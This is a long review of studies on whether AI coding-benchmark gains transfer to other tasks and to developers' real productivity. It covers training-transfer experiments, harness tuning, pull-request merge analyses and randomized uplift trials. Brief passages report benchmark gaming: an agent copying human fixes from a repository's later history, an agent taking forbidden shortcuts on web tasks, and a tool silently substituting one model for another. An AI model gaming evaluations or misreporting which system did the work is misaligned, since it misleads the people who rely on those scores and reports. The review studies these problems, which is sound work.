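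Training the smaller Qwen model on 500 examples of finding functions raised its SWE-bench score from 1.8% to 12.8%, slightly more than training on SWE-Gym's 491 real bug fixes did (10.6%). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the new examples came from stronger teacher models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, the models must have lacked skills that many software tasks share. After the Hybrid-Gym training, the larger model got stuck in a loop in 2% of its SWE-bench attempts, down from 29%.

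The researchers then changed one feature of the training at a time and measured the effect on 50 easier SWE-bench tasks. When the agent gave its plan in a message instead of writing it into a file, most of the benefit disappeared. Training on LiveCodeBench puzzles helped little, even when they were placed inside a dummy project that the agent had to open with the usual tools. Practicing on the 12 projects that SWE-bench uses was no better than practicing on others. For these models, learning to search a project and edit its files mattered more than knowing a specific project such as Django.

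Training on terminal tasks can also improve bug fixing. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (October 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to recover from its own failed attempts at terminal tasks. When an attempt failed, they saved the state of the computer and had the model try to complete the task from there. Its score rose from 20.2% to 34.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 45.2% to 58.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing. It also gained 11 points on a spreadsheet benchmark and 20 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

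This is the strongest sign of broad transfer among these experiments, but its cause is unclear. Before the reinforcement learning, the model was trained on about 6,000 successful recoveries by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, and may have learned general reasoning habits from them. Noticing an error and trying something else is also useful in almost any task, which would make recovery an unusually good skill to train. The 20-point gain in mathematics is limited evidence because it represents only six of the competition's 30 problems.

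Task labels are a poor guide to how much skill should transfer between benchmarks. Shayanfar and colleagues compared the human solutions in five coding benchmarks by how widely the changes are spread, how much code they add rather than remove, and how central the affected code is to the project. SWE-bench Verified and a subset of SWE-Gym differ on all three measures, although both consist mainly of bug fixes. Even training on "the same kind of task" therefore involves some transfer, though they note that these differences don't explain why transfer fails.

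### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Of the seven models, only DeepSWE improved on most of the additional tests. Its developers had trained it purely by reinforcement learning, whereas the other six learned from recorded attempts. This may explain the difference, because a model that imitates a teacher also picks up the teacher's phrasing and formatting, while one that learns from its own attempts may change less in ways unrelated to the task.

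But DeepSWE is a single case, and it started from a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Its gains of 0.3, 0.8 and 4.5 points could be due to chance. Still, they suggest that training for SWE-bench doesn't have to damage other skills.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning on records of software changes, with a reward for patches that resembled those written by humans. The model improved on five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding, while a version trained by imitation got worse on them on average.

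Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkyRL-Agent*, repeated DeepSWE's approach with the same starting model and R2E-Gym's tasks, then tested the trained model on other agent benchmarks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 24.4% to 39.4%. On an early version of Terminal-Bench, it solved 13 of 80 tasks, up from 11. It gained 1.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus, which tests searching for information, and 1.2 points on WebArena, which tests the use of websites. Cao and colleagues describe this as effective generalization, but each of these last three gains is small enough to be due to chance. All three are positive, so the training did no visible harm on those benchmarks.

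In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop, a search task, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. On average, the models gained about 46 points in the environment they trained in and about three in each of the others.

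The average doesn't show that training in one environment sometimes lowered scores in another. After training in the grid world, the larger model's score in the shop fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. One possible reason is that the grid world gives the agent a list of valid actions at each step, while the shop doesn't. Xi and colleagues found that transfer depended on such differences in what the agent sees and can do, as well as on the background knowledge it needs.

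Skills carried over much better within one environment. After training only on easy shopping tasks, the larger model improved by 60 points on hard ones. Training in several environments, together or one after another, gave better overall results than training in one.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) identifies two properties of a training environment that help an agent perform in unfamiliar ones: detailed descriptions of the agent's situation and tasks that require more planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant information to those descriptions also helped, perhaps because the agent had to learn what to ignore. Training an agent in an environment that shows only relevant information could therefore prepare it less well for real work.

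### A harness developed on Terminal-Bench

Developers can also improve an agent without training its model. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this with Monet, a Salesforce agent. Their system proposes small changes to the harness, such as new instructions or tools, and runs the altered agent on benchmark tasks. It accepts a change if the agent solves more tasks overall without failing too many it solved before. It also stores less successful versions, because they may contain useful parts that can be combined with other versions.

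This raised Monet's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 75.5% to 83.2% with GPT-5.5 as the model. The system chose the changes using the same 89 tasks, so some of the gain may apply only to those tasks. Zhang and colleagues then ran the harness, without further changes, on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 421 of the 500 tasks, or 84.2%.

They compare this with 80.8%, but that figure comes from a separate harness with special tools for fixing bugs. They don't report how the original Monet performs with Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, so we can't tell how much the work on Terminal-Bench helped. The difference of 3.4 points could also be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +8 if the two results are independent. Agentpedia lists a higher figure for the same model, 88.6%, though presumably in another harness. The experiment shows that a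 harness tuned on terminal tasks can still work well for fixing bugs, but it doesn't show that the tuning improved its bug fixing.

The changes look generally useful. The new harness adds seven skills for checking work. The agent is supposed to list what a finished solution must satisfy, compare its output with that list, and fix any problems before it stops.

Two other tests in the same paper include the missing baseline. On TerminalWorld, another set of terminal tasks, the score on the tasks used for tuning rose from 50.5% to 100%. On 41 held-out tasks, the number solved rose only from 25 to 28. That gain could easily be chance, and a harness from before this tuning also solved 28.

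The other test used imitations of well-known web applications. The system tuned Monet on 300 artificial requests, then tested it on 1,260 separate tasks, where its score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%. The tuning left out one application, a copy of Gmail, where Monet went from solving 15 of 60 tasks to solving 59. This is clear evidence that improvements to a harness can carry over to new tasks. But Monet began as a coding agent with little preparation for browsing, and Zhang and colleagues counted its many forbidden shortcuts as failures. GPT-5.5 in a standard browser harness already scored 86.1%, so much of the gain only brought Monet up to the level of an existing agent.

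Success with a harness is weak evidence about training, because the risks differ. Training changes the weights that the model uses for every task, so training on one task can make it worse at another. SWE-agent-LM-7B, for example, kept producing tool markup even when it had no tools. A harness doesn't change the weights, so if its instructions suit terminal work but interfere with writing a report, the user can switch harnesses and the model will write reports as well as before. People can also read a harness and remove a bad instruction, which they can't do with a bad habit stored in billions of weights. However, a harness can only make better use of abilities the model already has.

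### What applies to frontier models

Most of the models in these experiments have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and their extra training used a few thousand examples of one or a few kinds of task. Frontier models learn from a far wider range of tasks, which the experiments with mixed training suggest should reduce the damage to other skills and help more of the gains carry over. Small models also have more basic agent skills to learn, such as not repeating a failed command, so their gains may differ in size and pattern from those of frontier models.

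Shibaev and colleagues ran their three Django tasks on eight commercial models to check that the tasks were solvable. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4.1 on all three, by 8 points in generation, 13 in completion and 18 in repair. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3 points in generation and 27 in completion, but did 7 points worse in repair. Newer frontier models therefore tend to do better than their predecessors on programming tasks beyond SWE-bench, though not always on every one.

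These comparisons can't show what caused the improvements. A new frontier model may differ from the previous one in its size, its original training data and hundreds of kinds of later training. Django's code is also public, so any of these models may have memorized some of the methods it was asked to write. Researchers can avoid the first problem with the small models by comparing the same model before and after one course of training.

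The experiments give a reason to be cautious about a frontier model whose developer reports only bug-fixing scores. A model can gain 30 points on SWE-bench Verified and barely change on closely related work, so the developer has to test that work separately. But the small models' losses don't justify predicting that a frontier model will get worse at other work. To measure the effect of benchmark-like tasks on a frontier model, a laboratory would have to train two versions that differ only in whether they were trained on those tasks, then compare them on other work. Outsiders can't run that experiment because they lack the training data and the computing power.

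## June–November 2026: studies that change only the model

When a company announces that its new model has gained ten points on SWE-Bench Pro, buyers want to know how much more they would get done with it than with the model they already have. Trials that compare AI with no AI don't measure that difference. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, 45 minutes with the old model and 43 with the new one. A trial of the new model against no AI would find a saving of 28%, but the old model already saved 25%, so switching to the new model would save another two minutes.

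Comparing METR's first trial with its follow-up doesn't help much either, because other things changed between them besides the models. Studies that change only the model avoid this problem, and people may also be more willing to take part in them. Becker and colleagues lost participants who refused to work without AI, but a developer who has to use a slightly older model gives up much less.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) shows that simply comparing the users of two models can mislead. On seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Claude Opus 4.8 as a co-author and 89.2% of those that named Claude Fable 5, the model with the higher benchmark scores. Among the 226 developers who used both models, Opus 4.8's lead shrank from about 2.6 points to 2.1. Within the same developer and the same project,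 it was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Much of the original difference came from which developers used each model and on which projects.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received a US export control directive and suspended the model for all customers. Access returned on 1 July. During the suspension, the strongest model available was Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, 10.8 points below Fable 5's 80.0%. Because the suspension came from outside and affected everyone at once, Hua could treat it as an experiment. The same people worked on the same projects with a different model, and many of them could switch back to Fable 5 when access returned.

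Claude Code by default credits the model by name in each commit. Some developers let this line carry over into the description of the pull request, where GitHub's search can find it. Hua found 297 developers who had named Fable 5 in at least one pull request during its first three days. The comparison group consisted of 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 that summer and never Fable 5. For each pull request, Hua recorded whether it was merged within seven days, then fitted the equation

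*Y* = *α* + *γ* + *β*₀ · P0 + *β*₁ · P1 + *β*₃ · P3 + *ε*.

*Y* is 1 for a pull request merged in time and 0 otherwise. Each developer has a separate *α*, which accounts for lasting habits, and each calendar day has a separate *γ*, which accounts for anything that affected everyone that day, such as a holiday. The other three terms apply only to the Fable 5 group. P0 marks pull requests from the two weeks before the release, P1 those from the three days in June, and P3 those from the two weeks after access returned. The baseline is the suspension, so *β*₁ and *β*₃ measure how much more often this group merged its work in time when it had Fable 5 than during the suspension, after allowing for changes in the comparison group.

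The average of *β*₁ and *β*₃ is +1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Access to Fable 5 may have raised the share of merged pull requests slightly, or not at all.

The coefficient *β*₀ is a check on the method. It compares the period before the release with the suspension, and should be roughly zero because the group had no Fable 5 in either period. The estimate was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the estimate is larger in magnitude than the effect Hua was trying to measure, which indicates how much the merge rate drifts for other reasons.

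Hua repeated the main analysis with other weightings, definitions and samples, and the estimates ranged from −0.1 to +3.7 points. One was statistically significant, a gain of 3.6 points when every developer counted equally and all their pull requests were included, whether or not these named a model. With so many variants, one such result could be luck. But the equal-weight estimates are consistently higher than the main one, which averages over pull requests and so gives the busiest developers the most weight. A typical developer may therefore have gained a little more than the main estimate suggests.

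The number of pull requests didn't fall during the suspension either. The Fable 5 group opened 4.8 per developer per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua had no reliable comparison group for these counts, so a modest effect is still possible.

### The same comparison at five upgrades

Nineteen days is a short period, so Hua also examined ordinary upgrades. Anthropic replaced a model in its Opus or Sonnet series eight times between February and September 2026. For each upgrade, Hua compared the pull requests that developers who switched had opened using the old model in the week before to those they opened using the new model in the week after. Six of the upgrades have SWE-Bench Pro scores for both models.

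| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Change in share merged within seven days (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 | −9.7 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 to 5 | 5.1 | +1.8 | −0.6 to +4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 | −5.9 to +2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 | −7.8 to +0.9 |

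Hua's main estimate combines all of these except Sonnet 4.6 to 5, which had too few eligible developers. The five upgrades cover 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. On average, the share of pull requests merged changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. Judging from the published intervals, two upgrades, Opus 4.7 to 4.8 and Opus 4.8 to 5, supply about 85% of the weight in this average. Including the omitted upgrades, for a total of eight, changes the average only slightly, to −0.4 points.

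Hua's conclusion that the data rule out an average gain of more than 0.2 points is too strong, because that figure compares one week with the next without adjusting for changes that affected all developers. Developers who stayed with another model also merged a slightly smaller share in the second week. Subtracting their change gives −1.1 points (interval −3.1 to +0.9), or 0.0 (−2.5 to +2.5) if every developer is weighted equally. At least one upgrade was also affected by a fault in Claude Code, which lowered the quality of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 just after 4.7 came out. A gain of a point or two is still possible, but the data show no sign of a large one.

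### Access is not the same as use

The 297 developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything when they had it. During the three days in June, 82.3% of their pull requests in Hua's data named it. During the suspension the share was 0.9%, and after access returned it was only 26.9%. On average, the two periods with access differ from the suspension by

(82.3 + 26.9) / 2 − 0.9 = 53.7 points.

If Fable 5 affected only the pull requests it helped to write, the effect on each of those was almost twice the effect of access:

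1.4 / 0.537 = 2.6 points.

Hua gets 2.7 from unrounded figures, with a correspondingly wider interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

During the suspension, these developers merged 91.8% of all the pull requests they opened, so even a perfect model could have raised that share by only about eight points. The upper end of the interval from the suspension data therefore excludes almost no possible improvement in the work actually done with Fable 5.

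The timing isn't clear evidence for Fable 5 either. Hua's figures imply that the merge rate was about 0.7 points higher in June, when the group used Fable 5 for most of its work, and 2.2 points higher in July, when it used the model for about a quarter of it. If Fable 5 were the cause, the effect should have been larger in June. Both numbers are too imprecise to support a stronger conclusion.

The share for July is doubtful. Another 33.7% of that month's pull requests credited Claude without naming a model, mostly because one developer used a custom footer. If Fable 5 wrote them all, the average difference in use would be about 71 points and the effect per pull request would be 2.0. The share could instead be too high, because Opus 4.8 may have done some of the work credited to Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when Claude Code's safety filters flagged a prompt,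 it sent the prompt to Opus 4.8 and noted the switch only in a separate log entry. This happened in one out of five runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which helps explain why Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 there by only 1.6 points. Everyday web programming probably triggers the filters less often.

Many developers didn't go back to Fable 5 at once, perhaps because they hadn't missed it much. But until 7 July subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and Anthropic had just released Sonnet 5, so the delay isn't reliable evidence of what they thought of the model.

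### What a merge can show

A merge rate is informative if somebody decides whether the work is good enough. Hua checked who had merged 2,019 of the pull requests. Their own authors had merged 95% of them, and 90% had no approval from anybody else. The typical pull request waited less than half an hour. So a merge in these data usually means that the person who asked the agent for the code was content with it. That is a much weaker check than the review in which METR's four maintainers rejected much of the work that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

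The merge rate also had little room to improve. In the week before an upgrade, the developers who were about to switch merged 94.5% of their pull requests within seven days. 83.8% of these developers merged every one, so no model could have raised their rate.

Hua anticipated this objection and tried measures that could change more. About three quarters of the pull requests were merged within an hour, and that share didn't change with Fable 5 or after the upgrades. The merge rate also didn't rise among developers who had left a pull request unmerged the week before, though the interval for that estimate is −6.9 to +4.3 points.

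The best of these measures is the share of pull requests that fail an automated check, such as a project's own tests, because it doesn't depend on the author's mood. About 19% of pull requests with checks failed at least one. After the upgrades, that share changed by +0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +2.0. A model that made many fewer mistakes on the same tasks should have produced a visible drop. This is the study's most persuasive result, though checks catch only the faults they were written to catch. Developers undid 0.3% of merged changes within 30 days, whichever of the two models they had named, but at that rate even a large difference would be hard to detect.

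None of these results measures how long it takes to produce a pull request. Hua starts timing when the developer opens one, and by then most of the work is over. If Opus 4.8 needs four rounds of correction over an afternoon and Fable 5 gets the same change right in 20 minutes, the two merged pull requests count the same.

Saved time would increase the number of pull requests merged per week if developers used it for more pull requests rather than larger ones or time off. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. The paper's title is too strong for that result, because the data can't exclude a 10% increase in finished work from each new model, which an employer would be very glad of.

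The sample is also limited because only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in the description. Hua found that developers merged these about as often as the others, but the model may still have affected the two groups differently. During the suspension, only 84 of the 253 active developers in the Fable 5 group opened any pull request that credited Claude. It is impossible to tell which agent, if any, wrote most of the group's other pull requests.

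### Tasks the older model could already do

Hua suggests that benchmark gains didn't carry over to real work mainly because developers give agents work that the older model could already handle. Hua cites Anthropic's December 2025 survey of 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who said they mostly gave Claude low-stakes tasks that were easy to check. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

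This could hide a real improvement. Suppose one delegated task in ten is as hard as the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, and both models complete the other nine. A lead of 10.8 points on the hard tasks then becomes a lead of 1.1 points in the overall success rate. An effect of that size is consistent with all of Hua's measurements, but they can't distinguish it from zero.

If that's right, developers who get a better model should eventually give it harder work. Hua found no sign of this. After the upgrades, pull request descriptions were about as long as before and mentioned about as many files, and new features made up about the same share of pull requests. But Hua looked only one week ahead. It can take developers months to learn what a new model can be trusted with, so after a week they may not know that it can do tasks the old one couldn't.

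The paper also offers a second explanation, that the benchmarks represent real work poorly because they leave out vague requests and revision after review. If developers delegate only easy tasks, as the first explanation holds, a buyer with hard tasks should still pay for the better model. If the benchmarks are unrepresentative, the model with the better score may not do better on hard tasks either. Hua's data can't distinguish between the explanations, because almost none of the pull requests failed.

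### A fixed task for two groups

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) tested people on work hard enough to show a difference between the models. METR randomly assigned each participant to use Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task, with eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing AI model further training.

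People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight. They were therefore about 1.8 times as fast (8 / 4.4), a large difference for two models released four months apart.

The design avoids several of the problems that spoiled METR's follow-up trial. Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could withhold their best tasks, because there was only one task. The outcome also has no ceiling, unlike Hua's, which was whether a pull request was merged. A script that already runs twice as fast can still be made faster, so a better model can still score higher.

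Those same features make the task resemble a benchmark. The goal was clear from the start, and a computer could measure the running time without anyone judging the code. The participants didn't have to ask a customer what they wanted or persuade a maintainer to accept the result. Such tasks are also easy to train on, so newer models have probably improved most at them. The person's role was real, but the pilot tested the part of research where agents are strongest.

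The two models were also much further apart in benchmark score than Hua's. Opus 4.6 scores 53.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, 26.6 points below Fable 5. That gap is about two and a half times the one between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Because METR counted active human time, an agent that can work longer unattended may look faster even if the job takes just as long by the clock, although a busy researcher still benefits from spending less time on it.

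METR presents the study as a pilot of a method and published it in a series of notes that get less review than its full research. The study used only one task, so it can't establish a general rate. A model could be 1.8 times as useful for speeding up a script but barely better at fixing a web form, and adding participants on the same task wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Thirteen models assigned at random

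Ali Merali of Yale University had already used random assignment to compare models outside programming. In the first experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

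The second experiment, reported in another paper with the main title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), involved more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks from their professions that took about 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report or analyzing the results of an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 if experienced professionals in their field rated it at least 5 out of 7.

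Access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute, mostly a measure of speed, by 81% compared with no AI. The differences between models in the same experiment were far smaller. People took about 8% less time for each year later that their model was released (*p* ≈ 0.04). A trial that compares a model with no AI is therefore a poor guide to the value of an upgrade.

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to greater computing power and the rest to better methods. The evidence for this split is weak, because the estimated effect of computing power alone could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.31).

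The gains also depended on the type of work. A year of progress cut the time by 10.7% on analysis and writing, but by 4.8% on jobs that needed several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The 4.8% cut isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. This result shouldn't be applied to today's agents, because participants had a plain text chatbot with very limited access to tools and had to carry out the steps in other software themselves.

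Merali also had the models do the analysis and writing jobs alone, and colleagues graded the answers on the same scale. The models' grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People without AI averaged 3.5, and people with AI averaged about 4.3 regardless of which model they had. They improved on a weak model's draft but handed in worse work than a strong model would have produced unaided.

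Merali thinks that people stop once the work seems good enough, and that they can't improve on a draft much better than their own work. Participants may also have told the model less about the job than the researchers did, which would have made its drafts worse to begin with. The pay encouraged haste too, since participants earned more by doing a second job than by polishing the first. The translators' grades did rise with better models, so the effect isn't universal. Still, a benchmark score can be a poor forecast, because a real improvement in a model's answers may be lost before people submit their work.

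### How the results fit together

Merali's yearly gain is compatible with Hua's flat results, although Hua treats them as different findings. Anthropic upgraded its Opus models about every two months in 2026. At Merali's rate of 8% a year, two months of progress would cut task time by 1.4%. Even if developers used all the saved time to produce more pull requests, their weekly output would rise by only 1.4%, well inside Hua's interval of −4.9% to +10.2%.

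METR's result takes more explaining. One step is to allow for the larger distance between the models. If each benchmark point brought the same proportional gain in speed, which is only a guess, the 10.8 points between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would make people

1.8^(10.8 / 26.6) = 1.27 times as fast

on tasks like METR's. Now take a developer with a 40-hour week who spends ten of those hours on work that hard. The better model reduces the ten hours to 7.9, so the whole week's work takes 37.9 hours. Output could rise by 5.6%. The share of pull requests merged might not change at all, because the developer was going to merge nearly everything in the end.

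A gain of 5.6% would be valuable, but Hua's study would probably have missed it. An 80% chance of detecting it would require a standard error about half of Hua's for weekly output, and therefore roughly four times as many developers.

The gain from a new model also depends on what people choose to work on. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR distinguishes the uplift on people's old tasks, the uplift on the new tasks they take up once they have AI, and the gain in the value of their work, which can all differ widely. Fable 5 might save a developer an hour a week on the usual bug fixes while also making it practical to rewrite a slow part of the program that nobody would have touched before. Hua's comparison covers the weeks right after a change of model, so it mostly measures uplift on old tasks. METR chose a task on which a strong agent could help a lot, so its figure may be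 closer to the uplift on new tasks.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 does outperform Opus 4.8 when the work is hard and someone else judges it. In the Remote Labor Index results of July 2026, Fable 5 produced acceptable work on nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, though with three times the spending limit. In the bathroom project, the Center for AI Safety found Fable 5's floor plan more accurate and its 3D model more detailed. But 3D design is very different from the pull requests in Hua's sample.

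So a higher score can accompany much faster work on difficult, well-defined tasks but almost no change in a developer's ordinary week. Alternatively, the developers in Hua's study may have gained nothing, and METR may have happened to pick a task that suits Fable 5. To decide between these explanations, researchers could randomly assign developers one of two models for several months of their own work, record how long the work takes, and have reviewers judge the code without knowing which model wrote it. The developers would need enough time to discover what else the better model could do.

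## How far benchmark choice explains uneven skills

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, Patel remarked that AI models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left in 2024 and now ran Safe Superintelligence, also found this confusing. He said models did very well on difficult evaluations, yet a user who asked one to fix a bug might get a second bug, complain about it, and get the first one back.

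Sutskever offered two explanations. One, which he called the more whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other was about how people choose what to train on. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the developer uses all the text it can get. But for reinforcement learning, the developer has to choose which environments to build. Researchers who want a new model to score well at release may ask what training would help, and so, Sutskever said, "people take inspiration from the evals". He thought they did this inadvertently.

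Sutskever's explanation accounts for uneven skills only when combined with another of his claims, that models generalize much worse than people do. If practice on one kind of problem improved everything related to it, a company's choice of problems would hardly matter. Sutskever compared two students, one who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practices for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

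Sutskever was well placed to form an opinion, but he introduced his account of the companies' environment teams with "from what I hear" and said only that it could explain a lot.

In Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (July 2026), Waldek Mastykarz notes that "resolve an issue in a repository" is a task format that may look quite different from a company's own request, such as building a feature with three internal libraries while following the team's conventions. Mastykarz argues that if benchmark tasks often depend on test fixtures (the set-up code that tests rely on), developers will collect training data about them, and their models will improve faster at benchmark-shaped tasks than at the company's. Mastykarz illustrates this with two diverging lines but gives no measurements. The experiments with small models show that this can happen, as some gained 30 points on SWE-bench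 Verified and almost nothing on other tasks in Django.

One objection is that laboratories sell their models to customers, few of whom need old Django bugs fixed. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on what is "valuable" and "quantifiable". Laboratories have also partnered with companies whose software their agents might use. Anthropic has partnered with the biology platform Benchling, and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think these partners probably help to build training tasks. If a laboratory keeps finding valuable skills its model lacks and building training environments for them, it should fill the gaps one by one, whether or not anyone publishes a score for those skills.

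### What each explanation predicts

Sutskever's remark and the reply to it are two of at least four explanations for the uneven skill profile.

| Explanation | Why skills look uneven | Where gains should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | Developers train for the tests they publish | Mostly in the tested format, with smaller gains on close variants |
| Broad environment building | Developers have covered some kinds of work and not yet others | In every trained area, including those without a public benchmark |
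| Ease of checking | Training works best where a program can grade the result | Wherever automatic grading is possible, tested or not |
| Selective measurement | Researchers test only some kinds of work | Possibly everywhere, but only the tested gains are visible |

All four explanations are compatible with a steep rise in scores on SWE-Bench Pro, because it is a headline benchmark, customers pay for coding, a program grades the answers, and coding ability is widely measured. Telling the explanations apart requires cases where only some of these conditions hold.

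### Private code

According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The benchmark also has 276 private tasks, drawn from the code of 18 startups, which test how much of such a rise extends to code that the public can't download. The 2025 scores below come from the results Deng and colleagues first announced, and the 2026 scores come from their leaderboards as of September 2026.

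| Model | Scores from | Public tasks | Private tasks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

The best public score in the table rose by 38.4 points. The best private score, on code that the models had almost certainly never seen, rose by 33.7 points, nearly nine tenths as much. The difference of about five points is within the margin of error of about eight. Memorization of the public tasks therefore can't be the main reason for the improvement.

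Some of the improvement in scores came from changes to the test set-up rather than the models. GPT-5's score on the public tasks rose from 23% to 41.8% when the testers reran it with up to 250 turns and no spending limit. Its score of about 15% on the private tasks still comes from the original set-up, so the often-quoted drop from 41.8% to 15% is probably mostly due to the difference in set-up.

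The 2026 scores may also be unreliable because they were produced with mini-swe-agent, a harness that at one time let agents search a project's later history and find the human fix there. A user who reported the fault in March 2026 found that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this in about 20 of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The testers haven't disclosed whether they used the repaired version. If the private tasks also came with their history, keeping the code off the internet wouldn't have stopped agents from finding the fixes this way.

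The private tasks also have the same format as the public ones, so an agent trained on thousands of similar tasks from other projects should do well on both. Cognition, which makes coding agents, reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that it found no overlap between the repositories in its training tasks and those in SWE-Bench Pro. Checking for overlap is a sensible precaution against leaked answers, but it doesn't rule out gains from training on tasks in the same format.

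The newest models' public scores can't be compared with private ones. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89.9% on the public tasks in Anthropic's own testing, but neither it nor Claude Fable 5 had a score on the private leaderboard. The 858 held-out tasks would be the best check on the public score because they come from the same sort of open-source project, but Deng and colleagues use them for internal evaluation and don't plan to publish the results on the leaderboards.

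### Fresh tasks

Another way to avoid leaked answers is to test agents on bugs reported after the model's release. In an early test of this kind, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), an agent that solved 43.2% of the SWE-bench tasks solved less than half that share of recent ones, where the best result was 19.25%. Part of that drop may be because the recent tasks are harder. Better evidence comes from comparing the recent tasks with each other. The agent solved 22.96% of those from SWE-bench's own projects and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects had much less code. This four-point gap is consistent with an effect of benchmark choice, but it could be chance.

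By early 2026 agents were doing much better. SWE-rebench collects new GitHub tasks every month, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of its 57 tasks from February 2026. Several other models scored above 60%. These agents could fix bugs whose solutions they had never seen.

It is harder to say how fast they improved, because SWE-rebench changed its rules that month. It removed a limit of 80 steps and began telling agents the names of functions that the hidden tests call. The open model Kimi K2.5 went from 37.9% in January to 58.5% in February, although the model itself had not changed. Only scores from the same month are comparable. In February, Opus 4.6 was about five points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about four months older. The published error for Opus 4.6 is 0.66 points, but that covers only variation between repeated runs. With 57 tasks, chance differences in which bugs turned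 up that month add an error of about 6.3 points to each score.

Fresh tasks thus support the same conclusion as private ones. The skill is real and extends to unfamiliar bugs, but the format hasn't changed.

### Close variants

If benchmark choice explains uneven skills, an agent's advantage should shrink when the format changes a little. Datacurve's test DeepSWE makes one such change by replacing old fixes with new tasks, which people write from scratch for real projects. The instructions are short. In one task, the agent must add a step size to the way a small programming language cuts up lists, as in "every third item from here to there". The solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

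*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the problems in DeepSWE and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 led by 69.2% to 58.6%. TheWinCentral reports that GPT-5.5 also led Opus 4.8 on a later round of SWE-rebench. Part of Opus 4.8's lead on SWE-Bench Pro may therefore have come from something particular to that benchmark, such as its format or its faulty tests. But the difference in harnesses could also explain the reversal, because each company tested its own model on SWE-Bench Pro in its own harness, while DeepSWE runs every model in the same one.

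Another variant changes what counts as success. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, has a "basic" solve rate for passing the tests and a "tasteful" one that also considers code quality and design. The results in Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, are from July:

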